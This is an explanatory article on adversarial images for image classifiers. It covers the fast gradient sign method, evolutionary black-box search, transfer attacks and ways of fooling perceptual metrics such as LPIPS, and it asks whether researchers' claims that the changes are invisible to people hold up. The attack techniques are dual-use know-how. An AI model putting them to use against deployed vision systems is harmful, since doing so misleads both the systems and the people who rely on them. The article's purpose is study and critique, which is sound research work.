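# Adversarial images that people cannot tell from the originals: mutation operators, image size, datasets and the cost of fooling the classifier

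## How a picture is altered to fool an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial image is a picture altered so that a classifier mislabels it while people still see the original content. The term "adversarial examples" dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, who took photographs that a neural network labelled correctly, changed each one slightly, and got the label "ostrich" for all of them. They called the changes "imperceptible", and papers have used that word or similar ones ever since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, describes the original and the altered picture as identical to the human eye. Far fewer researchers have tested such claims by showing the pictures to people.

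### Pictures, classifiers and two datasets

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 that give the amounts of red, green and blue. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) treats a picture as a block of width × height × depth, where the depth is the colour channels. A 32×32 picture contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and a 224×224 picture contains 150,528, which is 49 times as many. A typical classifier accepts pictures of only one height and width, called its input size, and software resizes other pictures to fit. A common input size is 224×224. Researchers often divide all the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which makes the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record about 0.004.

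A classifier is a function that turns those values into a list of probabilities, one per class. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest probability. With ten classes, a photograph of a cat might get 0.93 for cat, 0.05 for dog and a total of 0.02 for the other eight. The list usually has no entry for "none of these", so a picture that fits none of the classes still gets a label.

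Training sets the function's many adjustable parameters. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples* that training lowers a cost function, a score of how wrong the network's answers are. A usual choice of cost is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For the cat above, that is about 0.07; if the network had given "cat" a probability of only 0.05, it would be about 3. Training computes the gradient of the cost, which is how much the cost would rise or fall if each parameter moved a little, and shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the cost. An attacker can run the same calculation on the pixels instead of the parameters.

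CIFAR-10 is one of two collections of labelled pictures that recur throughout this research. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 60,000 colour pictures of 32×32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, and 10,000 of the pictures form a separate test set.

ImageNet is far larger, with more than 14 million photographs and hand-checked labels (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Most work on adversarial images uses the part from a yearly competition, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training photographs from Flickr and other search engines. "ImageNet" usually means that part.

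### What counts as fooling the classifier

*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines an adversarial image in the usual way, as x′ = x + δ, where x is the original picture, δ is small, and the classifier's label for the altered picture, C(x′), differs from its label for the original, C(x). The perturbation δ is a grid of numbers the same size as the picture, and each entry, such as +2 or −1, is the amount added to one value in the picture.

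This definition uses a small change as a stand-in for one that people cannot see, so researchers must choose how to measure size. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation with the least Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values) that would produce a label of their choosing while keeping every value in the allowed range. An exact answer is hard to compute, so they used an approximate search. The average distortion over 64 ImageNet pictures was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than two of the 255 steps.

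Random noise of that size has almost no effect on the classifier. On small pictures of handwritten digits, the same team added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits barely readable, and the network still labelled 51% of them correctly. The perturbations they found by search had a standard deviation of only about 0.06, yet they reduced the accuracy of the network they were made for to zero. The effect depends on the particular pattern of changes to the pixels, and most patterns are harmless.

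An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are usually harder because they must raise the probability of one particular class above all the others, whereas an untargeted attack only has to lower the probability of the correct class. An untargeted success means less on a dataset with many similar classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 120 breeds of dog, and Kurakin and colleagues complained that untargeted attacks there tend to produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore also aimed each picture at the class that the network considered least likely, which produces mistakes such as labelling a dog as an airplane.

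A rarer goal is to make the classifier give every class the same probability, which is 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Chitic, Leprévost and Bernard call this the "flat" scenario in *Evolutionary algorithms deceive humans and machines at image classification*. They measure the departure from flatness as the sum over all classes of ((o_k − 1/ℓ) · log₁₀ o_k)², where ℓ is the number of classes and o_k is the probability of class k. The sum is zero when every probability equals 1/ℓ and grows as the classifier favours any class.

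In the doctoral thesis *Evolutionary Algorithm-based Adversarial Attacks Against Image Classification Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chitic calls a targeted image "good enough" if the target class has the highest probability, and "τ-strong" if that probability reaches a threshold τ. With 1,000 classes, the top class can in principle have a probability barely above 0.001, so a "good enough" image can fall far short of τ.

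Kurakin and colleagues call every picture they generate "adversarial", but they point out that none of their methods guarantees a wrong label. The usual measure of success is the attack success rate, which *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) defines as the share of altered pictures that the attacked model misclassifies. For targeted attacks, a stricter measure is the share of altered pictures that the model gives the attacker's chosen label.

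### What the attacker knows

The method for finding δ depends on the attacker's access to the system. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to submit pictures and read the answers. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, since they rely only on the interface that ordinary users have. White-box attacks make much stronger assumptions, and the main reason to study them is to learn how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary.

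Black-box attackers can make up for not seeing inside the target network in several ways. The first relies on a finding from the 2013 paper that adversarial images made for one network often fool another, even one trained on entirely different pictures. An attacker can therefore build a substitute network, use full knowledge of it to make adversarial images, and send those images to the real target. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) calls such attacks transfer-based and distinguishes them from query-based attacks, in which the attacker queries the target repeatedly.

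Some query-based methods estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and recording how the classifier's probabilities change. Others use no gradient. Researchers call an attack score-based if it uses the probabilities the classifier returns, and decision-based if it uses only the winning label. A classifier that returns all its probabilities gives an attacker more information than one that returns only the label.

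### Finding the perturbation

The best-known white-box method is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss J(x, y) with respect to the picture x, where y is the correct label. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each value in the picture would make the network's answer worse. The attacker then changes every value by the same amount ε in the direction that increases the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)). To aim for a particular label, the attacker computes the loss for that label instead and moves each value the opposite way, which lowers the loss. Kurakin and colleagues refined the method by taking many small steps, each changing a value by 1 out of 255. They recomputed the gradient after each step and clipped any value that differed from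 the original by more than ε. Papers usually write ε, the most any one value may change, as a fraction of 255, such as 8/255.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such tiny changes can be enough by considering a classifier that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, and the weights have average magnitude m, the total moves by ε · m · n. The changes all push the total the same way, so their combined effect grows with n even though each is small. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its increases and decreases largely cancel. They argue that modern networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same explanation to apply. As evidence, they changed GoogLeNet's label for an ImageNet picture using an ε equal to the smallest step of an 8-bit image. If they are right, larger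 pictures should need a smaller change per value, since a 224×224 input has 49 times as many values as a 32×32 one. This general prediction needs testing on real networks.

Kurakin and colleagues ran the attack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs against a network called Inception v3, with ε between 2 and 128 (out of 255). Even the smallest values halved the share of correct labels. At the top of the range, the one-step method changed the pictures so much that people could not recognise the content either. For the rest of their experiments they kept ε at 16 or below because, in their own judgement, people perceive such a change as slight noise "if perceived at all".

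An evolutionary algorithm needs no gradient. It is a search that keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and breeds the next population from the best. In the version that Chitic and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 against VGG-16, a network with 16 layers, the first population consists of identical copies of the original. The program submits all of them to the network and gives each a score, its fitness. It then passes the ten best on unchanged, throws away the worse half, and refills the gap with randomly altered copies of the survivors. The rule for these random alterations is the mutation operator, and here it changes most pixels by a single step when it touches them at all. Some candidates also swap a randomly chosen rectangle with one another. The program scores the new population and the cycle repeats until the target class reaches the required probability or the generations run out.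 No individual alteration has any aim. All the direction comes from the selection, and so from the fitness function, which for a targeted attack is

fitness = A · (probability of the target class) − B · (distance from the original).

The weights A and B change during the run, so that early generations mostly move towards the target label and later ones mostly move back towards the original image. In the flat scenario, the measure of flatness replaces the first term, with a minus sign because lower values are better.

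The evolutionary attack takes much more computation than the fast gradient sign method, which needs one pass back through the network. When Chitic tested the "good enough" version of the evolutionary attack on ten networks trained on ImageNet, with 100 originals each, it succeeded in 96.8% of the 1,000 attempts and took on average 2,712 generations and 16 minutes. However, it works on any classifier that reveals its probabilities, and the attacker doesn't have to train a substitute network.

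The fitness function has one term for the classifier's output and another for how a person sees the image, but the second only measures the distance between the pixel values of the original and altered images. From the resulting pictures, Chitic and colleagues conclude that a human "would likely" still put them in the original class. This is a weaker claim than saying that people cannot tell them from the originals, since a viewer can recognise a frog and still notice that the picture has been altered.

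Some attackers hardly need to hide their changes. Serban and colleagues observe that a machine cannot distinguish a small perturbation from a large one, so an obviously altered image does as much damage as a subtle one if no person ever looks at it. Invisibility matters when people do look, and Chitic counts an attack as successful only if the altered picture is "humanly indistinguishable" from the original. Whether a picture can meet this condition should depend on the marks the alterations leave, the number of pixels they can be spread over, what the picture shows, and how high a probability the wrong label has to reach.

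## What it means that a person cannot tell two images apart

Researchers who write that people cannot tell an adversarial image from its original could mean three things. The same-label claim is that people give both images the same label, so anyone who sees a frog in the original also sees a frog in the altered version. The no-suspicion claim is that a person who sees only the altered image does not suspect any alteration. The side-by-side claim is that a person who sees the two images together cannot say which one is altered.

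### How the claims relate

A claim that people cannot tell two images apart side by side is only useful if it specifies what they were asked. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing altered images on people, that a wall in the background looks natural in many colours, while a person or the sky does not. Suppose an attacker turns a cream wall pale green. People still label the picture "sofa", and those who see only the green version have no reason to suspect a change. With both versions on the screen, everyone sees that the walls differ, but they may not be able to say which image was altered. A stricter test shows them the original, labelled as such, and asks which of two further images differs from it.

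If people fail the stricter test as well, the other two claims follow, at least for the same people under the same viewing conditions. Someone who gave the two images different labels could use the label to pick out the altered one, and someone who found the altered image more suspicious could pick the more suspicious of the two. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) similarly argues that changing a person's label for an image changes what that person perceives, so nobody could make an adversarial image that fools people if such images had to be imperceptible by definition.

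That last step only shows that people suspect both images equally. They may well suspect the original, because ImageNet's photographs are old and modern viewers can find their low resolution and uneven lighting odd. Fazlija and colleagues therefore compare people's ratings of altered images with their ratings of originals, and allow a small difference between the two.

An altered image can raise no suspicion, or keep its original label, and still be distinguishable from the original. A photo in which a wall has been recoloured green raises no suspicion on its own, but the difference is obvious next to the original. Neither property implies the other. If an attack turned a convincing cat into a convincing dog, nobody would suspect anything, but the original label would no longer apply.

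Chitic and colleagues mention an earlier attack that changes only one pixel and may give it a very different colour from its surroundings, which can make it stand out. People still label a ship in such an image as a ship, but they may notice the changed pixel. In a 32×32 picture, enlarged enough to see, it is one of 1,024 squares and is hard to miss against plain water. Whether it makes people suspicious depends on whether they think of tampering or of a faulty camera. In a crowded photograph with millions of pixels, they might never find it, even with the original beside it.

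Faint grain over a clear sky is the hardest of these cases to judge. People would still give the image the same label, and a viewer who sees only the grainy version may attribute the grain to the camera, since real photographs taken in poor light look like that. The grain is much easier to see next to the clean original, because a smooth sky has no texture to hide it. The same grain over gravel might go unnoticed even side by side with the original. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) disputes the common claim that adversarial changes are imperceptible, reporting that visible marks appear when an attack has to work reliably against networks that resist it.

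### What the evolutionary-attack papers claim

Chitic and colleagues make the same-label claim about their altered CIFAR-10 pictures, which they expect people to give the original labels. They also say the pictures are "not entirely indistinguishable" from the originals, because the altered ones are usually noisier, and they name near-complete indistinguishability as a goal for later work. Only the three authors judged the labels, and all of them chose the original categories. They admit that this is a small sample and say they were working on a proper study. They also knew what each picture started as, which makes them poor judges of what a stranger would see in it.

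The paper's title says that the algorithms "deceive humans", which is imprecise. A person who calls an altered image of a frog a frog has made no mistake. The image deceives them only if they also believe it is unaltered, which requires the no-suspicion claim to hold.

Later work on the same algorithm sets a stricter standard. In *Evolutionary Algorithm-based images, humanly indistinguishable and adversarial against Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chitic, Topal and Leprévost write that a person would likely keep the original label "or even be unable to distinguish" the altered image from the original. These two claims need different evidence. The title and abstract make only the stronger one, that a human should not notice any difference.

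Chitic's thesis requires adversarial images to be "humanly indistinguishable" from the originals, but its chapter on CIFAR-10 repeats an earlier admission that the images are not entirely so. Taken literally, the requirement would disqualify them. For the ImageNet pictures, Chitic claims that the changes are unnoticeable to a human eye, "at least according to the paper authors". The ImageNet success rates measure only the classifier's response. In those runs Chitic also set the weight on distance from the original to zero, so the fitness function no longer rewarded resemblance. The images stayed close to their originals because the search starts from copies and changes them in single steps. They may well be very hard to tell from the originals, since such small changes are often hard to see, but the authors' own inspection is weak evidence for this.

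*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports a study in which 349 people recruited online looked at original and altered handwritten digits and said whether each picture was a digit and, if so, which one. The great majority of the altered digits remained recognisable. The study tested whether people give an altered image the same label as the original, not whether they can tell the two apart.

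### Forced choice and the just-noticeable difference

The standard test of whether people can tell two images apart side by side is the two-alternative forced-choice test. The viewer sees two images, one of them altered, and must pick the altered one, guessing if necessary. Over many pairs, a viewer who sees no difference will be right about half the time. Because the viewer must always pick one of the two, being cautious or suspicious does not improve the score.

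The chance level drops when there are more alternatives. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a three-way test, where guessing would give 33% correct, of noise meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. When the noise could change each pixel value by at most 4/255, volunteers picked the altered face 35% of the time, which the researchers treat as chance. At 8/255 they were right 60.8% of the time, as one would expect if they saw the noise in about 41% of trials and guessed in the rest.

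The just-noticeable difference is the size of change at which people start to notice reliably. The threshold is arbitrary, and is commonly set at 75% correct in a test with two choices, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. People who score 60% still see something some of the time, so a change smaller than the just-noticeable difference is not necessarily invisible. The threshold also varies between pictures and within a single picture, so a change that shows in the sky may not show in the grass.

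A score of 50% does not prove that a change is invisible, because if viewers are right in 50 of 100 trials, their true rate could plausibly lie between about 40% and 60%. To show that two images are indistinguishable, researchers have to say in advance how small a difference they will ignore, then collect enough answers to rule out a larger one.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

The no-suspicion claim needs a different test, in which people see one image at a time and say whether someone has altered it. The hit rate is the share of altered images they flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of originals they flag. The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because some people flag nearly every image.

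The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d-prime") combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formula assumes that each image gives the viewer some impression that something is off, which varies from one image to the next, and that the viewer flags any image whose impression passes a personal threshold. d′ is the distance between the average impression from altered images and the average from originals. In this model, it doesn't depend on where the viewer puts the threshold.

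Suppose that viewers flag 40% of the altered images and 10% of the originals. Then z(0.40) is −0.25, z(0.10) is −1.28, and d′ is about 1.03. Now suppose that another group flags 40% of both the altered images and the originals. Their d′ is 0, which means they cannot tell the two apart. A researcher who reported only that 60% of the altered images went unflagged would report the same result for both groups. A third, more cautious group might flag 10% of the altered images and 1% of the originals. The attack would seem more successful against this group, because 90% of the altered images go unflagged, but d′ is about 1.04, nearly the same as in the first group.

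The same model also predicts results in a two-way forced-choice test, where people pick the altered image from a pair. The expected share of correct answers is the proportion of the bell curve below d′/√2. With a d′ of 1.03, people who flag only 40% of the altered images when they see them one at a time should pick the altered one from a pair about 77% of the time. The 75% convention for the just-noticeable difference corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95.

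Real experiments differ from the textbook design in ways that affect the result. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people each judged 50 bird photographs one at a time. More than 80% spotted the alteration at 8/255. The photographs included originals, so the experiment also measured false alarms. But the researchers had warned people about the alterations and shown them examples, so it tested detection by people who were looking for alterations. Each person also saw the same ten photographs in five versions, so they could compare an image with versions they remembered.

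*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) reports a test of the stricter side-by-side question. Fifty people saw two images in succession and said whether they were completely identical. The researchers recorded true and false detections, and every tenth trial used two obviously different pictures to catch people who weren't paying attention. The alterations targeted nerve cells in the visual system rather than a classifier, but the method would work just as well for adversarial images.

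Some researchers drop the yes-or-no answer. *How Real Is Real?* (2024), the forerunner of SCOOTER, proposes a slider on which viewers rate how confident they are that an image has been modified.

### Viewing time, screen size and zoom

Each of these scores applies to a pair of images viewed under particular conditions. A person with normal vision can separate details about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) apart. A pixel on an ordinary desktop monitor is about 0.27 mm wide, which covers 1.5 arcminutes from 61 cm away but less than one from a metre. Fine noise that is visible up close can therefore disappear when the viewer leans back.

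Zoom has a larger effect on whether people notice the noise. Shrinking a photograph to half its height and width averages every four pixels into one, which halves noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel. Enlarging a 32×32 picture tenfold turns each pixel into a block that is easy to see. In Chitic's thesis, the noise in a large photograph should go unnoticed at the image's native size, not just after the image is shrunk to the classifier's input size. One of the thesis's examples has 1824×2364 pixels, about 86 times as many as a 224×224 input.

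Viewing time matters because the eye sees sharply only near the centre of its gaze. A viewer with unlimited time can search the whole picture instead of the few places they could look at in a few seconds. Differences are even easier to spot when the viewer flips back and forth between the two images in the same position, because any change appears as a flicker.

Laboratories that test picture quality fix the viewing conditions in advance. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) used a room with grey walls and controlled lighting. Viewers sat about seven picture heights from the screen, where a picture covers about 8 degrees of the visual field. They rated the altered image on a scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible", but they knew that it was always on the right, so expectation may have influenced the ratings. Online studies give up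 most of this control. A result from one set-up carries over to another only if the conditions are similar, so the claim that people cannot see a change is incomplete without the viewing time, the distance and the size of the picture.

### When a short glance changes the label

The 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues tested whether images altered to fool networks could also make people choose the wrong label, not whether people could see the alterations. The researchers made the alterations using ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the picture away from the centre, as the eye does. They let each pixel value change by up to 32 out of 255, which was twice the limit that Kurakin and colleagues had chosen and large enough for people to notice on the screen.

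Thirty-eight people sat 61 cm from a monitor and saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, at a size that covered about 14 degrees of the visual field. Ten frames of high-contrast noise followed to cut off further processing. The participants then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They were less accurate when the picture had been altered towards the wrong label, such as a cat towards "dog". To check that the alteration wasn't merely degrading the picture, the researchers also applied it upside down, which should degrade the picture about as much. People made more errors with the unflipped alteration, though the difference was only borderline for pictures of spiders and snakes. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 did worse with the unflipped alteration than with the flipped one.

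In another condition, neither answer was right. People might see an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the alteration's target label more often than chance in all three groups of pictures, so the alteration did more than confuse them.

According to Elsayed and colleagues, people with no time limit generally still see the original class in an altered image. The support for this is weaker than for the main result, consisting of printed examples that readers can inspect and an email survey that 13 participants answered afterwards. If this is right, people can give the original and altered images the same label when they study them but not when they only glimpse them. The researchers never asked viewers which images were altered, so the experiment does not show whether people can detect an alteration.

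## Formulas that stand in for the human eye

A person cannot judge at every step of an attack whether the picture still looks like the original. The evolutionary attack scores a whole population of candidates in every generation, and a single photograph can take thousands of generations. Attack programs therefore use a formula that measures how much two pictures differ. Researchers often use the same formulas afterwards to support the claim that people cannot see the change.

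### Adding up the pixel changes

Three formulas need only the perturbation. L0 is the number of values that changed, though some papers count pixels instead. L2 is the perturbation's Euclidean length, which Szegedy and colleagues minimised. L∞ is the largest single change, so an attacker who sets ε to 8/255 caps L∞ at that value. Chitic and colleagues leave out the square root in L2 and use the sum of the squared changes. This doesn't affect which of two candidates is closer to the original, but it makes the penalty in their fitness function grow faster, since doubling every change quadruples it.

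Here are three ways of altering a 32×32 colour picture, on the 0-to-255 scale:

| Change | Values changed (L0) | L2 | Largest change (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 1 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1 |
| Every value in an 8×8 square by 4 | 192 | 55.4 | 4 |
| One value by 55 | 1 | 55.0 | 55 |

The L2 distances are practically equal, but the pictures don't look equally altered. Raising every value by 1 brightens the whole picture by less than half a percent, which hardly anyone would notice. The square might show as a faint patch on a plain sky. The single change makes one pixel stand out as a dot. L∞ ranks the three changes correctly by visibility in this case, but L0 does not.

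L∞ fails differently, because it is the same whether one value reaches the limit or all of them do. In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, all with ε at 16/255. The average distance on LPIPS, a metric explained below, ranged from 0.155 to 0.343. The researchers blame the values at the limit, which produce coloured speckle and ringing along edges. People see such differences too. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people picked the 20 most altered-looking pictures out of 40. They chose 84% of the pictures from one attack but only about 30% of those from two others with the same ε.

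None of the three formulas depends on where the changes are. Shuffling the entries of a perturbation into random positions would leave L0, L2 and L∞ unchanged, even if the original pattern had spelled out a word. As *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out, the formulas can also give a large distance for a slight rotation or shift that is almost impossible to notice, because each pixel is now compared with a different part of the scene.

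Many papers report PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is L2 in another form. It is 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE is the average squared change per value, and a higher PSNR means the pictures are closer. All three changes in the table have a PSNR of about 48 decibels. Because PSNR averages over the values, it can be compared across pictures of different sizes, unlike plain L2. On a 224×224 picture, changing only one value in 49 by a single step gives an L2 of 55.4.

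### Structure, colour and network features

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two pictures instead of single values. For a window in the original and the matching window in the altered picture, it is

SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2·cov + c₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)).

Here μ and μ′ are the average values in the two windows, σ² and σ′² are their variances, and cov is their covariance, which is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the bottom of the fraction away from zero. The program slides the window across the picture and averages the results. Identical pictures score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1.

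Suppose an attack randomly moves every value up or down by 8, which adds a variance of 64. In a completely plain window, the original variance and the covariance are both zero, so with the usual c₂ of about 58.5, the SSIM score is 58.5 / (64 + 58.5), or 0.48. In a textured window with a variance of 900, the same noise gives about 0.97, although the L2 distance is identical in both. Averaging the window scores can hide a local flaw. If one window in a hundred scores 0.48 and the rest are perfect, the picture still scores 0.995.

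SSIM also puts too much weight on the finest detail. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares 34 metrics with measurements of human eyesight. People are most sensitive to light and dark bands that repeat two to four times per degree of the visual field, which is every 15 to 30 pixels on a screen with 60 pixels per degree. SSIM reacts most to much finer patterns. MS-SSIM, a version that repeats the calculation at several reduced sizes, comes closer to human vision.

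CIEDE2000 measures the difference between two colours by comparing their lightness, strength and hue, and weights these differences to match how well people tell colours apart. L2 has no such weighting, so it counts a change of 55 in blue the same as a change of 55 in green, although green contributes far more to how bright a pixel looks. But software applies CIEDE2000 to one pixel at a time, so a scattered speckle and a smooth tint can get the same score. The formula was designed for small colour differences, and Hammou and colleagues found that it underestimates large ones.

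LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, uses a neural network trained to classify pictures, usually AlexNet or VGG. It runs both pictures through the network, records the activations at several layers, and adds up the differences using weights fitted to human judgements. Identical pictures score 0. The judgements came from people who saw a reference picture and two distorted copies and chose the more similar copy. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took 12,227 of these trials in which everyone had made the same choice. LPIPS matched their choice in 92.4% of the trials, compared with 80.8% for SSIM and 79.7% for L2. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), LPIPS also correlated well with how easily people spotted several kinds of attack. However, *E-LPIPS* (2019) notes that LPIPS leaves out the raw colours of the input because it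 compares only the layers after them.

All of these are full-reference metrics, which compare a picture with its original. No-reference metrics such as NIQE need only one picture and measure how far its statistics depart from those of natural photographs, so they are more relevant to the no-suspicion claim than to the side-by-side claim. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), the altered pictures scored between 4.90 and 5.74 on NIQE, depending on the settings, and the originals scored 5.64. Lower scores are more natural, so some of the altered sets scored as more natural than the originals.

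FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two whole sets of pictures. The program turns each picture into 2,048 numbers with a network called Inception and works out the mean m and covariance matrix C of each set. The distance is

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID takes no account of which altered picture belongs to which original. If someone swapped the pictures around within a set, it would not change at all. It also depends on the number of pictures, and the 1,000 that Dai and colleagues used are too few to pin down a covariance matrix for 2,048 numbers.

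### What counts as a small number

Scores such as 0.067 mean little without something to compare them with. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, provide a useful scale. They altered pictures to change how confident a model was in its answers to questions about them, while keeping the answers the same. Their ε was 8/255. They then measured two harmless operations with the same metrics:

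| Change to the picture | Mean LPIPS (lower is closer) | Mean SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Near-lossless JPEG compression | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| The attack, ε = 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

On LPIPS, the attack is about eleven times as far from the original as the JPEG copy and slightly closer than the cropped one. JPEG is the fairer comparison because compression leaves everything in place, while cropping and resizing moves nearly everything in the picture slightly. Few people would notice two missing pixels at the edge, but *WARP* (2026), a benchmark for invisible watermarks, found that full-reference metrics overstate the damage from geometric changes of this kind. An attack with a score similar to the crop's could therefore be much easier to see.

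The averages also hide large differences between pictures. The highest LPIPS for a single picture was 0.385, nearly six times the mean. Khanmohammadi and colleagues write that the change is noticeable on close inspection in a minority of pictures, and they do not claim that it is invisible.

*T-MLA* (2025), which describes an attack on image compression, draws a stronger conclusion from the same kind of evidence. It takes an LPIPS of 0.01 as the threshold of visibility and concludes that its own changes are invisible because their mean is 0.0028. That may well be true, because 0.0028 is less than half the JPEG figure in the table. But the LPIPS of the two-pixel crop is more than seven times the threshold, so 0.01 cannot be the threshold of visibility for every kind of change.

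### From a small distance to an invisible change

The argument that nobody can see a change if the altered picture is within some distance t of the original depends on three assumptions. A change smaller than t must be equally hard to see wherever it falls in the picture, the same t must apply to every viewer, and the distance formula must remain accurate for pictures that a search program has optimised. Researchers can check the distance by arithmetic, and it is rarely disputed. The three assumptions are claims about eyesight and about the formula, and each has problems.

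Equally large changes to an image are not equally visible, mainly because busy texture hides changes that a smooth area would reveal, an effect called visual masking. In the experiments that Hammou and colleagues draw on, people tried to detect a faint striped patch on top of a background pattern. Once the background was strong enough to be visible, the patch needed more contrast to be seen as the background grew stronger. A very faint background of matching stripes made the patch easier to see. Attackers use masking deliberately. For example, *IAP* (2025) describes an adversarial patch based on the principle that people are less sensitive to changes in textured regions than to changes along edges.

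Hammou and colleagues scored how well each metric's response followed the human thresholds, with 1 as a perfect match. On noisy backgrounds, the two versions of LPIPS scored 0.84 and 0.90, although neither had been trained on masking data. SSIM scored 0.57, and PSNR and CIEDE2000 about 0.47. SSIM's low score is odd, since its formula penalizes noise less in textured windows. A likely reason is that its constant c₂ outweighs any texture with a standard deviation much below 8, while masking in people begins with far weaker texture. On plain backgrounds, LPIPS scored only 0.29 and 0.39, so it is a better guide to noise on gravel than on a clear sky.

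*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested a fixed t more directly, by finding the changes that people could only just notice. If a formula measured visibility, it would give the same distance for all of those changes. None of the formulas tested did, including SSIM and distances between network features. The 3-norm, the cube root of the sum of the cubed sizes of the pixel changes, came closest, but its distances still varied considerably.

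A single threshold also doesn't fit every viewer. The sensitivity curve that Hammou and colleagues use describes an average observer, and roughly half of all people can see a change at the average threshold. An attacker who wants nobody to notice has to make changes that even the most sensitive viewer can't see. Most metrics also have no input for viewing distance or zoom. On a screen with 60 pixels per degree, noise that alternates from pixel to pixel repeats 30 times per degree. Enlarging the picture tenfold lowers this to three, where people are most sensitive, but the L2, SSIM and LPIPS of the files stay the same.

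The formulas can themselves be fooled. Ghildyal and Liu took the trials in which everyone agreed and altered the copy that people had judged closer to the original until the metric rated it as farther away. No pixel value could change by more than about 4 out of 255. With many small gradient steps, they reversed 78% of the judgments that LPIPS (the AlexNet version) had originally got right, 54% of SSIM's and 24% of L2's. Changing a single pixel reversed LPIPS in 82% of cases. The researchers judged by eye that the alterations were imperceptible, which is doubtful for the single pixel because the pictures were only 64×64. Newer metrics have the same weakness. *LipSim* (2023) reports that a tiny perturbation halved the rate at which a metric called DreamSim agreed with people.

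Plain L2 is hard to manipulate in this way because altering a picture cannot change its L2 distance from the reference by more than the L2 size of the alteration. Learned metrics lack this protection, and *R-LPIPS* (2023) explains that they inherit their underlying networks' sensitivity to adversarial changes.

These experiments mostly show the metric exaggerating changes that people can hardly see. An image designed to fool one network may get an inflated LPIPS score from another, so a high score doesn't prove that people can see the change. The more serious error for a claim of invisibility is a visible change with a small distance, which the experiments don't demonstrate directly. But they do show that a learned score can change a lot without a matching change in appearance, so an attack that keeps LPIPS low during its search may end up with changes that the metric misses. Its low score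 is therefore weaker evidence of invisibility than the same score on an image that nobody had optimised against the metric.

### Reporting several metrics at once

Dai and colleagues conclude that no single score is enough, because metrics can disagree about the same altered pictures, an optimiser can attack them, and FID depends on how the pictures are prepared and how many there are. They report nine metrics: six full-reference, two no-reference and FID. Of the seven original attacks, OPS had the best NIQE and the worst FID, while MDCSMI had the worst NIQE and LPIPS but about half the FID of OPS. Either attack could therefore look stealthier than the other in a paper that reported only one of these metrics.

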